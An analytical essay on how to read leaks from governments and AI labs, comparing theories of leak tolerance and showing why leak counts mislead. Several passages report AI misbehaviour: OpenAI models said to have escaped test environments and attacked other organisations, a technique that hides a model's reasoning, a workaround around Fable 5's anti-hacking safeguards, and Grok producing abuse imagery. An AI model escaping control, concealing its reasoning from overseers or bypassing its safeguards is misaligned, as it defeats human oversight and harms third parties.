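In *Creaky Leviathan*, a response published the same year, Rahul Sagar, then a political scientist at Princeton, accepted most of the account of pleaks. But he doubted that leaders tolerate *true* leaks, which no one in charge wanted. He thought leaders would stop those if they could.

He first challenged the camouflage argument. Experienced readers can also judge whether a story was planted by considering who benefits from it. Senator John McCain and several commentators had already worked out that the White House was probably behind the drone disclosures. If informed readers can spot a plant, leaders gain little by letting real leaks go unpunished.

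Sagar then defended the older explanation. If the Justice Department routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to publishers abroad, as Snowden did with the Guardian. Polygraphs are unreliable and bad for morale. News organisations treat almost any leak inquiry as an attack on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, and a public that distrusts state secrecy tends to side with them. Sagar compared the Justice Department to a guard dog that has stopped biting trespassers because its owner kicks it for doing so. He also questioned whether leakiness builds trust, since revelations about Vietnam, the Iran-Contra affair and Iraq may have reduced it.

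The two explanations are hard to separate because Pozen includes the political damage from enforcement in his explanation and Sagar treats it as a constraint. But they differ on what happens when a constraint weakens. If Sagar is right, punishment should increase as leakers become easier to trace, whereas Pozen predicted that prosecutions would stay rare even with better technology. The eight cases under Obama seem to support Sagar, but they were still very few compared with the number of leaks, and Pozen suspected that they happened only because the White House had stopped discouraging prosecutors.

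Britain's government has somewhat more legal power to block publication than the American government, but it prosecuted 12 people under its Official Secrets Act between 1990 and 2013, about as many as the United States. That suggests legal limits aren't the main reason for American restraint. The comparison is rough, because Britain has a much smaller population. Earlier unpopular prosecutions had also made British officials cautious, which is the kind of political pressure Sagar had in mind.

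Two other kinds of evidence would help more. Researchers could show experienced reporters old stories whose anonymous sources have since been identified, and ask them to pick out the ones the government had planted. If the reporters did little better than chance, the camouflage argument would look much stronger. Internal records of decisions not to pursue a leaker would show whether officials thought they couldn't win the case, feared bad publicity, or didn't mind the leak. For now, Pozen seems more convincing about senior officials, whom agencies could discipline quietly but rarely do, while Sagar seems more convincing about people like Manning and Snowden, whom the government did try to punish.

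### Frequent leaks without suppressed dissent

Both scholars agree that senior officials leak often and for advantage. Whichever of them is right about enforcement, the main lesson for reading leaks is that an organisation can leak constantly while its junior staff are content, or at least silent. Ten stories about a cabinet dispute may come from two rivals and their assistants. Readers can infer from them that there is a fight at the top, but can learn almost nothing about whether anyone would listen to a junior analyst with a concern.

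Leaks from below can still be important. In February 2017, weeks into Trump's first term, Hess said the "avalanche of leaks" didn't really fit any of his categories. To him it looked like a war between the civil service and a president it considered inexperienced and dangerous. He was reacting to that week's headlines, but if he was right, dissent from below can also produce a great many leaks.

The form of a leak gives some clue to its source. Pozen argued that people who hand over documents, especially in bulk, tend to be more junior and more estranged from their leaders. Senior officials can just talk, because reporters will believe them without documents.

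### From governments to companies

Pozen thought some of his arguments might apply to other institutions, but he didn't test them on companies. AI labs differ from the US government in at least six relevant ways.

AI labs have no classification system like the government's. The US government made more than 95 million classification decisions in fiscal 2012, and declassifying anything is slow, so a president who wants to explain a secret programme may find it easier to plant a story. A chief executive can publish a blog post the same afternoon, and so has less need to plant stories and less reason to tolerate leaks that disguise the planted ones. Deniability is still useful to a company, as Apple's phone calls to reporters showed. Officials also take secrecy rules less seriously when almost everything is secret, and the same could happen at a lab that marks every document confidential.

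Government employees sign confidentiality contracts, as company employees do. The larger difference between government and companies is who decides whether to enforce them. A criminal leak case usually has to get past an agency's own lawyers and then the Justice Department, and either can stop it. At a company, the executives whom a leak embarrassed can usually decide on the punishment themselves, though they still have to find the source. If they know who it was and do nothing, the disclosure may well have been a "pleak", something between an unauthorized leak and an authorized plant.

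**Equity.** At a lab, unvested shares make getting caught more expensive, as in the worked example, but they may also change what people leak. Employees with large stakes gain money when a story raises the company's value and lose money when it lowers it, so they should leak less damaging information and perhaps more flattering information, particularly before a share sale. Research on Washington can't test this because officials own no shares in the government.

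Most American companies can fire people more easily than a federal agency can fire a civil servant. But political appointees, whom presidents can also remove, by most accounts leak more than the protected civil servants below them. The threat of dismissal evidently doesn't stop people who expect leaders to tolerate the leak, or who can find another job. A famous researcher with offers from three rivals is in much the same position as an appointee, while a junior employee on a work visa is not. The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 show that labs do sometimes use their power to fire employees.

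Foreign governments read American leaks, but the damage is usually hard to measure. A commercial rival that learns how an AI lab trained a model may be able to copy the method. Lab leaders therefore have good reason to tolerate gossip about a reorganisation but punish technical leaks severely. If few technical details leak, that may only mean the lab guards them well, whatever its staff think of the leadership.

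**Weaker constitutional protection.** The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing an employee for talking to a reporter. But courts give government leakers little protection too, and even civil liberties advocates have widely accepted that agencies may fire them. The bigger difference is political. A president who pursues leakers can expect the press to call it an attack on free speech, while a company protecting its trade secrets will probably face less of that criticism.

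These differences make government tolerance of leaks a poor guide to how companies will treat them. Pozen argues that government leaders put up with leaks because they gain from them, while Sagar argues that legal and political obstacles keep leaders from suppressing them. A lab's leaders gain less from leaks and face fewer obstacles, so both accounts suggest that a lab will punish leakers more readily than the federal government does. A lab that asks the public to trust it on safety may be an exception. Its promises would be more believable if outsiders expected its staff to speak up when it broke them, so its leaders might have some reason to tolerate dissent leaks.

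The motives for leaking that Hess identified should apply almost unchanged at AI labs, because vanity, grudges and lost arguments exist in any large organisation. Pleaks and quiet punishment should occur there too, since executives also brief reporters without clear permission and can drop a colleague from meetings. Senior people leak in companies as well. Santa Clara University's *The Ethics of Leaks* discusses leaks from Hewlett-Packard's board, though one case can't show how common this is. A leaked document is a weaker clue to its source at a lab where thousands of people receive the same memo, because anyone from a vice-president to a new recruit could have forwarded it.

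The risk of punishment also affects how much a leak reveals. Pozen pointed out that readers can infer from an illegal disclosure that the source thought the matter was worth some risk. If labs punish leakers more often than the government does, a leak from a junior employee is better evidence of strong feeling than a typical leak in Washington, though the same leak from an executive whom nobody would dare to fire is not.

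## What can a count of leaks tell an outsider?

An organisation's leak count is the number of stories published in a given period that rely on material leaked from it. An outsider can compile one from a newspaper archive. Ranking AI labs by this count can mislead, because a lab's size, press interest and luck affect the number whether or not its staff are unhappy.

### The arithmetic of a leak count

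The number of published dissent leaks to expect from one lab in a year is:

*expected dissent leaks = staff with access × share of them with a serious grievance × chance that such a person leaks × chance of publication*

A serious grievance here means an objection strong enough for the person to consider taking it outside the lab. The chance that such a person leaks depends on every factor in the engineer's calculation above. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose nobody leaks more than once a year and each published leak produces one story.

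The table applies the formula to three imaginary labs. Reporters publish half of the leaks they receive from each.

| Lab | Staff with access | Share with a grievance | People with a grievance | Chance that each leaks | Leaks a year | Published leaks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontented | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| Large | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 2% | 4 | 2 |
| Blocked | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 8% | 4 | 2 |

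At the discontented lab, one employee in five has a serious grievance. The large lab has no unusual problem and leaks as often only because it has four times the staff. At the blocked lab, few people have a grievance, but those who do are four times as likely to leak because no internal channel works. The leaders of these labs should do quite different things, but an outsider would see two leaks a year from each. Low trust can also produce two expected leaks a year, for example at a lab with 1,000 staff where 10% have a grievance and each of those has a 2% chance of leaking.

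Dividing the number of leaks by the number of staff helps a little. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about the crash reports that US regulators collect from self-driving car companies. A system that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash, so a raw count reflects both its behaviour and how much people use it. Per 1,000 staff, the large lab has half a leak a year and the other two labs have two each. Even with that difference, an outsider couldn't tell widespread discontent from a broken channel. The formula also requires the number of staff who could open a given document, not the headcount, and outsiders rarely know that number.

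The chance of publication can change too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research by van der Meer and colleagues showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even though accidents became less frequent. AI labs are much bigger news than they were a few years ago, so editors may now run stories they would once have turned down. If the chance of publication rose from 50% to 100%, the count would double at all three labs without any change inside them.

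Some stories in the count have nothing to do with dissent. What an outsider sees is roughly:

*observed count = published dissent leaks + published self-interested leaks + plants that pass for leaks*

Suppose the large lab's executives plant three flattering stories before a share sale, and two feuding vice-presidents leak against each other three times. The large lab's count for the year rises to eight, of which only two are dissent leaks. A reader who compared that total with the discontented lab's two would wrongly conclude that the large lab was the unhappy one.

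### How much of the count is luck?

If leaks happen independently of one another, with a true average of two a year, the number in any year follows a Poisson distribution. About 14% of years would have no leaks, 27% would have one, 27% two, 18% three, and 14% four or more.

A lab that averages two leaks a year can have none one year and four the next, even if nothing there has changed. Two such labs would finish a year at least two leaks apart about 44% of the time. Chance also makes real changes easy to miss. If dissent at a lab doubled and the average rose to four, it would still have two leaks or fewer in about 24% of years.

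The swings are probably larger in practice, because leaks aren't independent. One unpopular decision can prompt several people to talk in the same week, and a reporter who has one source inside a lab can use that person to find another. Counting over five years would average out some of the luck. But a young company may double its staff and replace half its executives in that time, in which case much of the count would reflect a company quite different from the current one.

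### Two counts from Washington

In July 2017, Republicans on the US Senate's homeland security committee released a count of leaks from President Trump's first 126 days in office. Their staff searched a news database for phrases such as "U.S. officials" and "people familiar with". They listed at least 125 stories and compared the total with those for the same period under Presidents Obama and George W. Bush.

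*US Senate report on leaks and national security is deeply flawed* (2017), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, criticises how Senate staff counted leaks. The staff counted only eight leaks of classified information in Obama's first 126 days, but they left out stories about the "torture memos", which authorised harsh interrogation, because those memos concerned events under Bush. They did include former FBI director James Comey's memos about his conversations with Trump, which were not classified. Both choices made Trump's officials look more prone to leaking by comparison. The staff also did not compare how serious the leaks were, and Reason's *Do Americans Have a Right to Know If Their Government Is Incompetent?* complained that they gave little evidence of harm.

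CPJ exists to defend journalists, so its hostility is unsurprising. But it accepted that there may well have been more leaks under Trump, and Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told CPJ that the report was convincing on that point. There probably were more leaks under Trump, but the size of the gap isn't reliable. The search phrases also turn up plants as well as leaks, which better bookkeeping wouldn't fix.

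The Justice Department has figures for a longer period. When an agency believes someone has disclosed classified information, it can send the department a "crimes report", or referral. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, obtained the yearly totals for 2009 to 2015, and its *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) added the total for 2016. Letters from the Justice Department (2019) and from Mallory (2023), an information specialist there, give the totals for 2017, 2018 and 2020. The 2019 figure comes from The Intercept's *Trump Administration Referred a Record Number of Leaks for Criminal Investigation* (2021).

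| Year | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 44 | 33 | 41 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 18 | 37 | 120 | 88 | 71 | 55 |

These figures have one advantage over the Senate's in that they should exclude most known plants and accidents, because agencies don't refer disclosures that were accidental, trivial or officially authorised (FAS, 2019). Referrals averaged 39 a year under Obama and 104 a year in Trump's first two years. Steven Aftergood, who ran FAS's project on government secrecy, thought at the time that a big increase in leaking was the likely cause (Euronews, 2019).

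More detailed records later suggested that much of the increase came from changes in how agencies reported leaks. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for the records and described them in *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump*. The CIA sent 75 of the 120 referrals in 2017. Over the previous ten years, it had made 93% of its referrals in the year it opened a file on the suspected leak, but in 2017 only 41%. Its new director, Mike Pompeo, had made leaks a priority, and the agency had apparently gone back through old cases. Most of these dated from 2016, and some from 2014 and 2015.

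The count can be roughly corrected. If 41% of the CIA's 75 referrals were new, about 44 were old cases. Moving those back to 2014–2016 leaves 76 referrals for 2017 and raises the average for the three earlier years from 32 to about 47. The 2017 count is then about 1.6 times the earlier average, down from nearly four times.

Some of the remaining increase may also reflect agencies' greater willingness to refer leaks. David Laufman, who supervised the department's leak investigations until early 2018, told POGO that White House pressure seemed to have produced a surge in referrals, with a higher share of weak ones. Aftergood told POGO that the president's complaints may have led agencies to refer cases they would once have ignored or handled themselves. The low figure for 2015 may likewise reflect agencies' choices about which leaks to refer. In 2013, after an outcry over the department's pursuit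 of journalists, Attorney General Eric Holder said it would explore ways for agencies to deal with leaks internally.

Leaks may still have increased in 2017. A former CIA official recalled that stories about the Russia investigation were so common that a manager greeted one with, "Well, that's another referral." But the totals don't show how much of the rise in referrals came from more leaking and how much from more reporting of leaks. In July 2026 the Pentagon and the Justice Department set up a joint task force to find and prosecute leakers, according to WMAL's *Hegseth* (2026), so referrals could rise again even if leaking doesn't.

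The totals also give a small leak the same weight as an enormous one. Manning's diplomatic cables began to appear in 2010, when agencies made fewer referrals than in an average Obama year. On the day in 2013 that the Guardian published its first story from Snowden's files, the National Security Agency made two referrals. An agency can also have leaks when its count is zero. The State Department made no referrals under Trump, although Pompeo's aides investigated leaks there after he became secretary of state in 2018. The information in those leaks was not classified, so the cases were not counted.

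The count also depends on which stage of the process a researcher measures. *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that agencies made 183 referrals over five years, while the FBI investigated only 26 leak cases. Most referrals didn't contain enough information to start an investigation, typically because the agency hadn't identified everyone with access.

### NASA's warning about voluntary reports

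Aviation has a much larger collection of reports from insiders. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can describe a dangerous incident in confidence, and the FAA gives them limited immunity from penalties in return. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

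According to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*, NASA warns against using even that many reports to measure how common a problem is. It notes that people choose whether to report, some have never heard of the system, and others file mainly for the legal protection. The FAA advises that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends." NASA's *ASRS Database Online* adds that NASA doesn't verify them.

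The number of aviation safety reports NASA receives, for example, depends partly on how it collects them and how much people fly. Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* records that reports from cabin crew rose from 61 in 1997 to 388 in 1998, after NASA introduced a form designed for them. Reports from air traffic controllers later rose from about 1% of the total to about 10% after a new reporting programme for them began, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Total reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft.

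Leaks are a worse sample than NASA's reports because leakers take a risk, while pilots gain some protection by reporting. An outsider studying one lab may also have only a handful of leaks. A trusted reporter who starts covering AI could affect a lab's leak count the way the new form affected the number of reports from cabin crew.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* notes that overlapping records can sometimes help estimate what a count misses. Suppose one newspaper obtained ten leaks from a lab, another obtained eight, and four were the same. The usual estimate of the total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. This assumes that the newspapers work independently, but reporters chase each other's scoops, and a source may deliberately give two papers different material. The result would also estimate only the number of leaks, not the number of unhappy employees.

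The FAA considers voluntary reports very effective for identifying hazards. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Nobody needed to know how many pilots had been confused. A leak can be useful in the same way if the reader pays attention to its content.

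### Features that separate the three readings

An outsider can learn more about whether a leak came from dissent, weak internal channels or low trust from seven features of the leak than from the number of leaks. The table shows what to expect in each case, based on inferences from the model of the employee's choice, not findings from a study of leaks.

| Feature | Dissent | Weak internal channels | Low trust |
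|---|---|---|---|
| What the source disclosed | A disputed decision, such as a military contract | A specific problem that someone could fix, such as a security hole | A broken promise, or different stories for staff and the public |
| Whom it hurts | Leaders who support the decision | Managers who ignored the problem | Top leaders personally |
| Number of independent sources | Several people with the same objection | Often one person or team | Several people with unrelated complaints |
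| Seniority | Any rank, including executives who lost the argument | Mostly junior staff, who can't reach the leaders directly | Any rank, including people who work closely with the leaders |
| Documents or impressions | Documents about the decision | Records of earlier warnings | Messages that contradict a public statement, or descriptions of the mood |
| Timing | Close to the decision | After a warning has gone unanswered | After a broken promise, and then on many subjects |
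| Whether the source first raised it inside | Yes, and leaders listened but disagreed | Yes, and nobody acted, or someone punished the source | Often not, because the source expected no good to come of it |

As Sagar argued, asking who benefits from a story also helps readers spot planted stories. This works less well for stories about quarrels among executives, because a story that damages one executive usually helps another.

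The number of sources can overstate how much independent evidence there is. Six employees who all heard about a meeting from the same colleague are closer to one source than to six. Former employees may be independent of one another but describe a company that has since changed. Documents can prove what leaders decided, but rarely how most of the staff felt about it. Interviews are better evidence of the mood, although a reporter may hear mainly from people angry enough to talk.

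The source's seniority would be very useful to know, but reporters usually leave it out. The last feature in the table is often easier to learn, because a source whose warning was ignored has good reason to mention it. It is also probably the most informative feature, since it should differ across all three readings.

### Putting a number on a clue

A **likelihood ratio** measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation doesn't help to choose between them. To use the ratio, a reader starts with the odds they would have given before the observation and multiplies:

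*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a newspaper publishes a leak about a security hole at a lab. The source gave the newspaper two emails reporting the hole to the lab's hotline and says nobody replied. A reader wants to know whether the lab has weak reporting channels, or its channels work and the source disagrees with a decision. Before seeing the emails, the reader thought disagreement was three times as likely, so the odds of weak channels were 1 to 3, or a probability of 25% if these are the only two explanations.

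The reader then guesses how often a leak would come with such emails. If the guesses are 40% at a lab with weak channels and 5% at a lab where the source merely disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 5, or 8. The odds of weak channels become 8 to 3, so the probability rises from 25% to 73%.

The result depends heavily on the guess of 5%. A source can leave out a reply that would weaken the story, and a reader who thinks this is fairly common might raise the guess to 15%. The ratio then falls to about 2.7 and the probability of weak channels to 47%. That is still well above 25%, so the emails are useful evidence even to a suspicious reader.

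The same method shows how little the leak count adds. The discontented, large and blocked labs all average two published leaks a year, so any particular count is equally likely at each of them and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The count is only a little more informative when the averages differ. The chance of four leaks in a year is about 20% at a lab that averages four and 9% at a lab that averages two, a ratio of about 2.2. A reader who saw four leaks would have some evidence that the lab leaks a lot, but would still not know why.

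A reader can multiply the ratios for several clues only if each clue adds something new. Suppose the leak about the security hole appeared a month after the second email. Timing is one of the seven features, but a leak that includes unanswered emails must come after those emails, so the delay adds little new evidence. Giving the delay its own ratio of 3 would raise the probability of weak channels from 73% to 89%, mostly by counting the same evidence twice. A separate ignored warning from an engineer on another team would be a better reason to multiply a second time.

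## What do the leaks from AI labs since 2023 show?

There seems to be no complete list of leaks from AI labs. The nearest substitute is *Anonymous Sources*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that helps insiders at AI companies who want to report a concern. It describes 16 stories about AI safety, out of 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected and tracked between March 2025 and February 2026.

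### Sixteen insider stories

Seven of the 16 stories are about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta, one about Anthropic and none about Google DeepMind. These totals have the usual weaknesses of a leak count, and AIWI also includes stories whose insiders didn't work at the lab. The table sorts the stories by AIWI's descriptions of the sources.

| Sources, as AIWI describes them | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Anthropic | Total |
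|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former staff of the lab | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| People "familiar" or "involved", employer not given | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government officials, alone or with others | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Named people alongside anonymous ones | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

OpenAI has the most stories overall, but xAI has the most that clearly came from its own staff. Part of that difference comes from how reporters describe their sources, since many of the people "familiar with the matter" in the OpenAI stories were probably employees. Others may have been outsiders. For example, the three people "directly involved" who described delays at Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, could have worked for a partner such as the Japanese investor SoftBank, which was arguing with OpenAI about where to build.

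The stories that came from government officials reveal little about a lab's staff. One reported that Trump officials were using xAI's Grok chatbot to scan federal workers' messages for hostility to the president. Its sources were nearly 20 people who knew about the government's cost-cutting team, and AIWI files it under xAI only because Grok is xAI's product. The only Anthropic entry concerns the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. It mentions unease among Anthropic's engineers, but the six sources included senior Pentagon and administration officials, who had their own reasons to talk because they were on the other side of the dispute.

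Five of the 16 stories are about harmful products or rushed safety tests, three of them at xAI. The rest include stories about a disappointing Meta model and OpenAI's legal demands on its critics. One story draws on more than 250 interviews by a reporter who was writing a book about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Those interviews are a different kind of evidence from a memo passed on by an employee.

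AIWI's list leaves out 14 cases that the group tracked but considered unrelated to safety, and everything before March 2025 or after February 2026. It also misses some relevant stories within those dates. For example, in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish research, with a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. One employee said the lab had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, while a person close to the company said it did not block papers about security flaws.

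The DeepMind story fits the dissent reading fairly well. Several people objected to the same decision, which their leaders had made deliberately. Their motives were partly professional, because a scientist who can't publish will find it harder to get the next job. The story also shows that a zero in AIWI's tally doesn't prove that a lab's staff never talk to reporters.

### Leaked documents and changed policies

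In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed by it.

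A few days later Vox published leaked documents, including the founding papers of the company that held employees' shares. Altman had signed these papers, which gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

This case is the strongest evidence for the low-trust reading. The leak was about pay and fair treatment, it hurt the most senior leaders personally, and the documents were hard to reconcile with what chief executive Sam Altman had just said in public. An employee who doubted his first answer had little reason to raise the matter with him again. The leak also seems to have worked, although Altman said the company had already started revising its exit papers, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

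A leaked document also led Meta to change its policy. In August 2025 Reuters reported on 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots that permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules, so the document is strong evidence about what the company's management would accept, but weaker evidence about the staff. AIWI describes the source only as an anonymous Meta employee and records no earlier complaint inside the company. The source was probably appalled by the rules, but someone with a grudge could also have leaked the document.

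### Three stories about haste at OpenAI

Complaints that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe reached the press at least three times in 19 months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the testing, including someone who had tested the o3 model. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account, according to AIWI. Some of the eight may have been outside testers, in which case their complaints are better evidence of OpenAI's schedule than of its employees' mood.

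The New York Times published the next story on 29 September 2026, and The Straits Times republished it the following day as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails seen by The New York Times, two employees had told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Months later, models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on problems that people reported. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) is the same article, so the two count as one leak.

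This is close to the imaginary case of the security hole and the two unanswered emails, and the same arithmetic suggests weak internal channels. But according to The Straits Times, executives told the two employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Even if that was a bad reply, it shows that the warning reached people who could act on it, and that they decided the release date was more important. "Ignored" could therefore mean that the channel failed, or that it worked and the employees lost the argument.

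The Reuters investigation of November 2026, published in AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI had recently found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, and federal agents had charged one of its engineers with putting it there. Five people told Reuters that staff had been warning about poor security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

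These employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The internal channel worked in the sense that concerns reached people who could act on them. Yet the complaints went on for years, and the employees may have been tolerated but discounted, like the in-house critics of the Vietnam War whom Hirschman described.

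OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in security. The same article contains some support for this. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach, and one said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security work in August 2026. The move came before either newspaper story appeared, so publication did not cause it. It may have been a late response to the internal warnings, a reaction to some other event, or both.

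The favourable details also suggest that the sources had different aims. A source who tells a reporter that the boss has started to fix the problem may be a satisfied critic or an ally of the executive in charge. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned in April, took the harsher view under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

The three stories are stronger evidence together than separately because they came from different newspapers and concerned different teams, but described the same preference for speed. They may not be fully independent, since some sources may have spoken to more than one reporter. But the emails were written at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how management behaved.

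### Wide access and the Astra report

The Reuters story also describes broad internal access to information at OpenAI, which could affect how often the company leaks regardless of how its staff feel. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI said it held much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls and had restricted access to other sensitive material.

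The expected number of leaks rises with the number of staff who have access, so technical leaks from OpenAI should fall if its new restrictions hold, even if staff morale doesn't improve.

On 1 September 2026 The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which described a new technique that improved the performance of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, but meant that the model would reveal less of its thinking. *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) explains that most advanced models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps in English, which people can read to check what the model is doing.

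A safety researcher who wanted outsiders to worry about the technique would have had good reason to leak this, as would an engineer who was proud of it or an investor who had heard about it in a briefing. A company might even plant such a story, since the same report credits Astra with improvements in coding and operating a computer, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep the method from its rivals. The subject of the leak is weak evidence of who leaked it, because the same fact can impress some readers and alarm others.

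### Former staff on Grok

In February 2026 the Washington Post reported that safety teams at X and xAI had repeatedly warned management that the companies' AI tools could help people make sexual images of children. X is the social network that Musk merged with xAI, and Grok is built into it. More than half a dozen former employees talked to the newspaper and disclosed internal documents. They said the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025, while Musk pushed staff to increase the time users spent on the service.

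An earlier story makes this account more believable. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI workers, who labelled and reviewed material used to train Grok, told Business Insider that they had come across users' requests for such images, which Grok had sometimes produced. In 2024 xAI had filed no reports with the American centre that collects such reports, while other companies had filed about 67,000 related to AI. The two groups did different jobs and spoke to different reporters about five months apart.

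Repeated warnings to management suggest weak reporting channels. The complaint about Musk's priorities is closer to dissent, because the sources thought the company was deliberately neglecting safety to win users. Resignations are weak evidence of dissent, because a broken channel alone shouldn't make people more likely to quit. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026, and staff complained to the Financial Times about long hours as well as safety. Some founders may have had better offers, but the departures and complaints are hard to attribute entirely to a faulty reporting system.

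All the Washington Post's sources had already left, so they no longer had a job to lose. Their anger may also have been about how they lost their jobs. AIWI's entries include no reply from the company, so a reader can't tell whether management disputed the warnings or the size of the safety team.

The Washington Post story probably didn't cause the French police raid on xAI's offices, though it may have added to the pressure on the company. AIWI counts the raid among the story's results because it came days after publication. But police rarely plan a raid in a few days, and AIWI also says that the earlier Business Insider story had set off a criminal investigation in France.

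### Messages sent to the whole staff

Many famous leaks are recordings or copies of something a chief executive told all staff. In January 2025 several news outlets obtained recordings of a Meta staff meeting at which Mark Zuckerberg complained that everything he said leaked. Meta later dismissed some employees for leaking. The recordings are very little evidence of how most employees felt, because any one of the many people who could listen might have leaked them.

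Suppose each person who hears a message has a 1-in-50,000 chance of passing it to a reporter. With 50,000 listeners, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With 2,000 listeners, roughly the number who received Amodei's memo about the Pentagon, the chance is about 4%. Meta employed more than 70,000 people, so leaks from its meetings would be expected even if almost every employee kept quiet. A leak from a smaller lab is somewhat better evidence that its staff are willing to talk, though it may still reflect one person's decision.

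OpenAI had a leak of this kind in the same week as the Amodei memo. CNBC reviewed a partial transcript of a staff meeting at which Altman discussed the company's new Pentagon contract. As Techdirt quotes the transcript, he told employees who might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, "You don't get to weigh in on that." The source could easily have been an employee who wanted a say. But Altman was also clearly stating OpenAI's position that operational decisions belong to the government, and someone who agreed with him might have seen no harm in sharing the remark.

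At least two messages from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have leaked. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his admission that this would "enrich dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

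An employee who joined Anthropic because of that argument might have leaked the message in protest. That would make it a fairly serious dissent leak, because the message concerned the company's purpose and a decision by its leader. Low trust is a less natural explanation, because Amodei had told the staff about the compromise himself and admitted its cost, which is roughly the opposite of saying one thing and doing another. He probably wouldn't have written so frankly if he had expected every message to leak, so the message is also evidence that he trusted his staff at the time.

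The March 2026 memo mainly damaged Anthropic. The Decoder reports that investors were pressing for a truce while Amodei tried to negotiate with a senior Pentagon official. The source's motive is unknown, and the published memo does not show an employee objecting to Anthropic's own conduct.

### Two Anthropic stories about Washington

In June 2026 Anthropic got into another fight with the government, which Nolan (2026) recounts in *The week that changed AI*. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's newly released model, Fable 5, from helping hackers. Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary. A day later the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, then issued an order barring foreign nationals from using the company's most powerful models. Many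 of Anthropic's customers and employees were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

On 17 June the New York Times published internal chats among Anthropic employees under the headline "Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them". According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted*, some of the employees were convinced that the administration was trying to harm the business. Anthropic itself said that the government had overstated narrow flaws that were already known.

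Employees voiced anger in these leaked chats, but mostly at an opponent outside the company, and they and their leaders were on the same side. Gizmodo notes that even some OpenAI employees defended Anthropic. Someone counting leaks that show discontent at AI labs could easily include these chats, and would then be counting support for management as evidence against it.

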